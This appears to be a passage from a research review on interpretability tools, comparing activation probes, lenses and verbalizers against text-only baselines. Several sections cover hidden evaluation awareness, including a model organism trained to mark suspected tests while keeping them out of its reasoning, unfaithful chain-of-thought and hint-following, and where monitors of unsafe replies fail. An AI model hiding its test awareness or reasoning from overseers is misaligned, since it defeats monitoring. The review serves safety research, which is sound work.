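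Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test for these illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and patches along the rest. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is a good direction, and the output fell from 5 to 1.8. They conclude that the test rejects good explanations, because real representations normally include some variation that later layers do not use.

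The example depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original test does this and say that it would make the discrepancy larger, but working through the arithmetic gives a smaller one.

| Direction | Output after patching | Ineffective part removed | Ineffective part removed, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third value | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mix of first and second values | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

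The good direction looks worse than the suspicious one without rescaling, but both pass after rescaling because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. It does not show that the rescaled version rejects good directions.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching in the feed-forward layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% right on the task. They think Makelov and colleagues failed to find any relevant structure because of how they trained and evaluated the directions. Their evaluation mainly measured the change in the score difference between the names, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same.

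Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, generalize the dispute. They compare each learned patch with copying the whole activation at the same place, which needs no training. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction. For example, suppose a layer contains x and −x, and later layers add them. Copying both values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 leaves the sum at 0, while copying only the first raises it to 4.

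Editing along a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. On film-review sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, which steers DAS toward parts of the activation whose effect the rest would normally cancel. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared. The usual objective also produced effects at places inside the networks where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

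This partly supports both sides. Wu and colleagues were right to suspect the training, but the problem also occurs with the standard objective and in many models beyond the experiments they criticised. As Makelov and colleagues warned, a successful patch does not show that the network normally uses the direction. Comparing a patch's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation reveals when the patch's effect is too large. This comparison would not catch the mixed direction in the tiny network, because copying all three values also gives 5. A researcher would have to notice that the second value is zero in every normal run.

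## Do tools that read activations beat tools that read the text?

A reading of a model's activations can change with the prompt and beat every random control, yet provide no information beyond the prompt's text. For example, a probe that detects the word "test" in a prompt may look like a detector of test awareness, but a simple text search would detect the word equally well.

A text-only baseline does the same prediction task as the tool but uses only the text. The simplest baselines count words. TF-IDF, a common one, gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection of texts. In a stronger baseline, a language model reads the text and answers the question directly.

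### Why beating chance is not enough

The forum post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The author then deleted the tag in the prompts that marked the user as on the free tier, and the score fell to 0.50, which is what guessing gives. Deleting a random span of the same length only lowered it to 0.88.

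Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this problem. The tag separates the two kinds of prompt, so a probe that detects it will easily beat a shuffled-label baseline. But a word counter would match the probe, because the tag is in the text.

The same audit can also support a probe. The test of a direction linked to refusing requests used harmful and harmless prompts with the same trigger words. The probe scored 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a baseline using text statistics.

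*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to pass both kinds of test. The probe must score at least 0.65 at some layer and beat both 20 runs with shuffled labels and a TF-IDF classifier given only the prompt. A probe on the embedding of the last token must also score within 0.10 of guessing, because that embedding contains none of the model's processing of the question. The researchers dropped one of the tested combinations because it scored 0.634 on this last check.

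Text-only baselines can change the interpretation of published results. Abdelnabi and Salem reported a probe for test awareness in Qwen3-32B with 95.1% accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) trained a word counter on the same sentences that reached 96.5%. Its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing", which is unsurprising because a language model had picked the positive examples by looking for sentences that showed test awareness. The released code also let some test examples, or close relatives of them, into the training data. After *PRISM* removed duplicates and kept related prompts together, the word counter still reached 96.0%.

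A tool that reads activations cannot beat every possible method that reads the text. An activation contains no more information about a property than the text it was computed from, just as BERT's vectors contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. A method with access to a copy of the model could even recompute the activation from the text. If a tool beats a particular text-based method, such as counting words, a better text-based method might still match it.

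### Tools that describe activations in words

Probes and lenses have a fixed set of possible outputs. Some newer tools use a language model to describe an activation in sentences, and this model has knowledge of its own.

| Tool | How it works | How it could answer without the target model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Inserts an activation into a model that is processing a prompt designed to draw out a description | Identify the subject from the activation and recall facts about it |
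| Trained decoders, including activation oracles | A model trained on activations paired with questions and answers | Recover the input text and answer the question from that |
| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | One model describes an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the description | Describe the prompt and fill in plausible details |

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they call LatentQA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe an activation together with another that rebuilds the activation from the description, so a description is good if the second model can use it to rebuild the activation accurately.

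Suppose a researcher takes the activation at the word "Paris" and asks a decoder which country the city is in. If the decoder answers "France", the model under study may have already computed the country and stored it in the activation. Or the activation may contain only "Paris", and the decoder may supply "France" from its own training. The answer is correct in both cases, but the researcher learns something about the studied model's computation only in the first.

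### Answering the same questions without activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested these explanations. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

They began with a benchmark that earlier papers had used to support such tools. It asks for facts like the currency of the United States, in six categories. The tools received activations from a model that had read the subject. The baseline was the same kind of model, given the original text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the averages over the six categories:

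| What the reader received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every position (trained decoder) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither tool beat the text baseline on average. Patchscopes did much worse, even though the researchers inserted the activation at each layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them. The trained decoder for Llama did significantly better than the text baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), but significantly worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58).

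In the next experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, which averaged 0.64 on the benchmark, the same as the trained decoder. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text to explain the decoder's score. A good score on this benchmark cannot rule out that the decoder works by recovering the text, though the experiment does not prove that it does.

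To test for privileged information more directly, the researchers needed facts that only the target model had learned. They invented people, wrote biographies of them and fine-tuned the target model on the biographies. The reader then had to name each person's country and their favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. In the first version, these attributes fitted the person's name. The second version shuffled the attributes between people, and the third used invented ones.

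The table averages the published scores over the six attributes. In the last two rows, the researchers had also trained the reader on the invented facts.

| What the target model had learned | What the reader knew | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Could guess from the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing useful | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
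| Invented attributes | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented attributes | The invented facts | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Nothing about these people | The invented facts | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The tools did best when the model reading the activations could guess or already knew the answer. Shuffling the attributes removed most of their success. When the tools read a model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes still scored 0.12, mostly from sports and board games, where Li and colleagues suspect some of its many attempts were lucky guesses.

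The last row is the clearest evidence that the tools use their own knowledge. They scored about as well when the target model had never learned the facts as when it had. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in these two tests. But because the scores are similar, we can't attribute success in the fourth row to the target model's knowledge.

The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret because a tool cannot report a fact that is missing from the activation. In the test with at most ten values per attribute, a simple probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so even a faithful reader might not have found much. The experiments also used models with 8 billion parameters and mainly short factual questions. As a better test, Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs on which the target and reader give different answers, then checking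 whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

### Checks on newer description tools

NLAs avoid one of these problems. The describing model receives a single activation, without the prompt or a question, so it cannot guess the answer from a question's wording. But it is still a language model and can add details. Kantamneni, one of the tool's developers, notes that NLAs struggle with numbers and often confabulate specific details of this kind.

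This matters most for intermediate steps that never appear in the text. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether published NLAs could reveal a model's steps when it solved a maths problem without writing them down. Its answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

An NLA may also describe the prompt correctly while omitting what a researcher wants to know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, the blogger jaisood audited two published NLAs and found that they could mention an influence on the model but did not report whether it had changed the outcome. If the influence is a hint in the prompt, a text search can find it too, but the prompt does not show whether the hint changed the answer.

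Another approach is to check each claim in a description against the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used a probe to check 1,200 claims about text before the activation. Of these, 733 were false. The probe flagged 27 claims as false, all correctly, and could not judge 63% of the 1,200. The researchers then trained the target model to make information about earlier text easier to decode. After this training, the probe could judge every claim, and none of the 1,200 new claims were false. This method still could not check claims about text after the activation, because the activation does not contain it.

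Researchers can also test a tool by adding information to the activation that is not in the text, as in the injected-thought experiments. One forum commenter reported that an NLA could name injected concepts even when the model denied noticing them. A tool that reads only the text would fail this test by design, so success shows that a tool can read activations, but not how often its descriptions of unedited activations are right.

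### An audit with silently followed hints

*probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* links to a public repository for its audit method, sieve-audit. Its author later applied a similar audit to the J-lens. The results appeared in two forum comments, one of them on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The figures below come from those comments, which differ on one figure.

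In the audit, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions on tasks that were hard for it to verify, such as counting and adding digits. Every prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The lens had to distinguish cases where the model followed the hint from cases where it worked out the right answer. Detecting a hint didn't help, because every prompt had one. The author also discarded cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

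The author chose a list of lens words using two ways of phrasing the hint, then tested it on 282 cases with three other phrasings. The words included "suspicious" and "mysterious". At layer 20, the results were as follows:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| J-lens, full input | 0.746 (interval 0.685–0.802) |
| TF-IDF on the prompts | 0.690 |
| Trained decoders, full input | 0.843–0.911 |
| J-lens, written reasoning removed | 0.620 (interval 0.553–0.687) |
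| J-lens, random text of matching length removed | 0.574 or 0.59 |
| Probe, written reasoning removed | 0.612 |
| J-lens, same questions without hints | 0.591 (interval 0.532–0.659) |

The lens scored higher than the word counter, but not by the margin the author had set in advance. The word counter used only the prompts, while the full input to the lens also included the model's reasoning. The result therefore doesn't quite show that the lens failed to beat reading the transcript, which is how the comments describe it. A baseline that also used the reasoning might have scored higher than 0.690.

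Removing the reasoning roughly halved the lens's advantage over guessing, from 0.246 to 0.120. Removing random text lowered performance at least as much, whether the correct figure is 0.574 or 0.59. The lens's performance therefore did not depend on the reasoning alone. The test does not show how much it depended on the reasoning, because removing any text of that length seems to disrupt the lens's reading.

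The trained decoders did far better on full inputs, but after the removal they gave the same output every time. They may have been reading the model's reasoning, in which case a text reader might match them. Or they may have failed because the inputs were unlike those in their training. The removal test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The last row of the table is a check for false positives. The author removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so there was no hint-following to detect. The comment describes the resulting 0.591 as chance, but the interval excludes 0.5. The lens seems to have picked up something about the questions themselves. For example, the model may follow hints more often on hard questions, and hard questions may produce words like "suspicious" even without a hint. This could explain a substantial part of the original 0.746.

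The audit suggests that the J-lens picks up some signal related to hint-following on this model, but it does not show that the signal is better than what a reader could get from the text.

### A model that marks when it recognises a test

In the hint audit, the label was the model's choice of answer. Evaluation awareness is harder to label, because a prompt's source does not reveal whether the model recognised it as a test. Asking the model afterwards does not give a definite answer either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

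The researchers therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it not to discuss evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning.

The organism's use of the symbol depends on explicit statements about whether it is being evaluated and on the format of exam questions, but much less on the suspicious content of a request. With a system prompt identifying it as one of the fictional models, the organism used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of real user conversations from WildChat. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, the rate was 5.0%, rising to 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not an evaluation,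 the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built the tools on the original Qwen model, so none of them encoded the symbol's meaning. For the J-lens, they measured the total probability of each of three groups of words: words related to evaluation, words related to deployment, and unrelated words as a control. They tried 22 readouts in all, including the evaluation score alone and the evaluation score minus either the control score or the deployment score.

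Subtracting one group from another removes changes that affect both equally, so a control group can help when the lens gives more probability to all the listed words on some prompts than on others. Subtracting a word's average over other prompts would not change AUROC here, because it lowers every case's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

The tools worked best just before the model began its reasoning:

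| Prompts | J-lens, evaluation minus deployment | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (hard reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens did best overall, using a longer list of words than some of the other readouts did. A readout labelled as Anthropic's had a median of only 0.531. No tool was reliable on all four datasets, and none clearly beat guessing on Triggers, a set of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The medians may be somewhat too high, because the researchers compared 22 lens readouts at 11 positions and highlighted the best.

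The BBH results show why a text-only baseline is necessary. All the BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any score in the table. One probe outside the table reached 0.931 on BBH but scored below 0.5 on the other three datasets, so its BBH score is little evidence of evaluation awareness.

However, the one-word rule has an unfair advantage, because a researcher can find it only by looking at which prompts produce the symbol, and the tools weren't given those labels. A fairer text baseline would be another language model that reads each prompt and judges whether it looks like a test. Researchers could also use this baseline on real conversations, where they couldn't find a one-word rule because nobody knows whether the model suspects a test.

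The activations may still contain the information despite the disappointing scores. The tools were built on the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the organism represents evaluations. The result also comes from one organism trained with one method. In an earlier organism, *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 for probes on two models, even after removing written signs of awareness. But those probes had learned to separate evaluation-like contexts from deployment-like ones, and that distinction may also be visible in the prompt.

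### Where activations have done better

Some probes have beaten strong text readers. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations significantly outperformed humans, capable language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning. Chan and colleagues note that written reasoning often misrepresents how the model reaches its answer, so the activations could contain information that the text lacks.

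*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) also found that, when a hint had led the model to rationalise an answer, probes on activations from after the reasoning beat monitors that read the reasoning. Probes on activations from before the reasoning did about as well as the monitors, which could be useful because they would allow a warning before the model has written anything.

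The comparison also depends on what the probe predicts. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports that probes on Qwen2.5-7B could consistently identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning, but anyone who reads the prompt can identify it too. Predicting whether the model followed the hint is a better test of what the activations add.

### When failing to beat the text matters

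A company that wants to catch unsafe replies can already search their text or have another model read it. An activation tool that catches only the same cases adds cost but no protection.

Two monitors with equal scores may still catch different cases. Suppose a text monitor and an activation monitor each catch 70 of 100 unsafe replies. Together they catch only 70 if both catch the same ones, but 95 if the activation monitor catches 25 of the 30 that the text monitor missed. Researchers should therefore measure how many more unsafe replies a combined monitor catches than the text monitor alone, at the same rate of false alarms.

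The comparison should also include cases where the text is uninformative. Nanda sees tools that read a model's activations as a complement and backup to monitoring its written reasoning, partly because more capable models can do more work without writing it down. A tool that only matches a text reader on today's models could become useful if written reasoning becomes less informative. Showing this would require tests like the hint audit, in which the written reasoning does not mention the behaviour.

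A text reader's success is mostly irrelevant to a claim about mechanism. Anyone can work out that "the animal that spins webs" is a spider, so no lens could beat a competent reader at naming the animal. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the model uses an internal representation of the spider to count its legs, and their evidence is the spider-to-ant exchange.

The same distinction applies to the test-awareness probe that *PRISM* examined. The word counter undermines the claim that the probe's 95.1% accuracy reveals an internal representation of awareness. But Abdelnabi and Salem's main finding was that steering along the probe's direction changes how often the model complies with requests. A word counter cannot test that claim, and *PRISM* recommends comparing the steering with a matched control instead.
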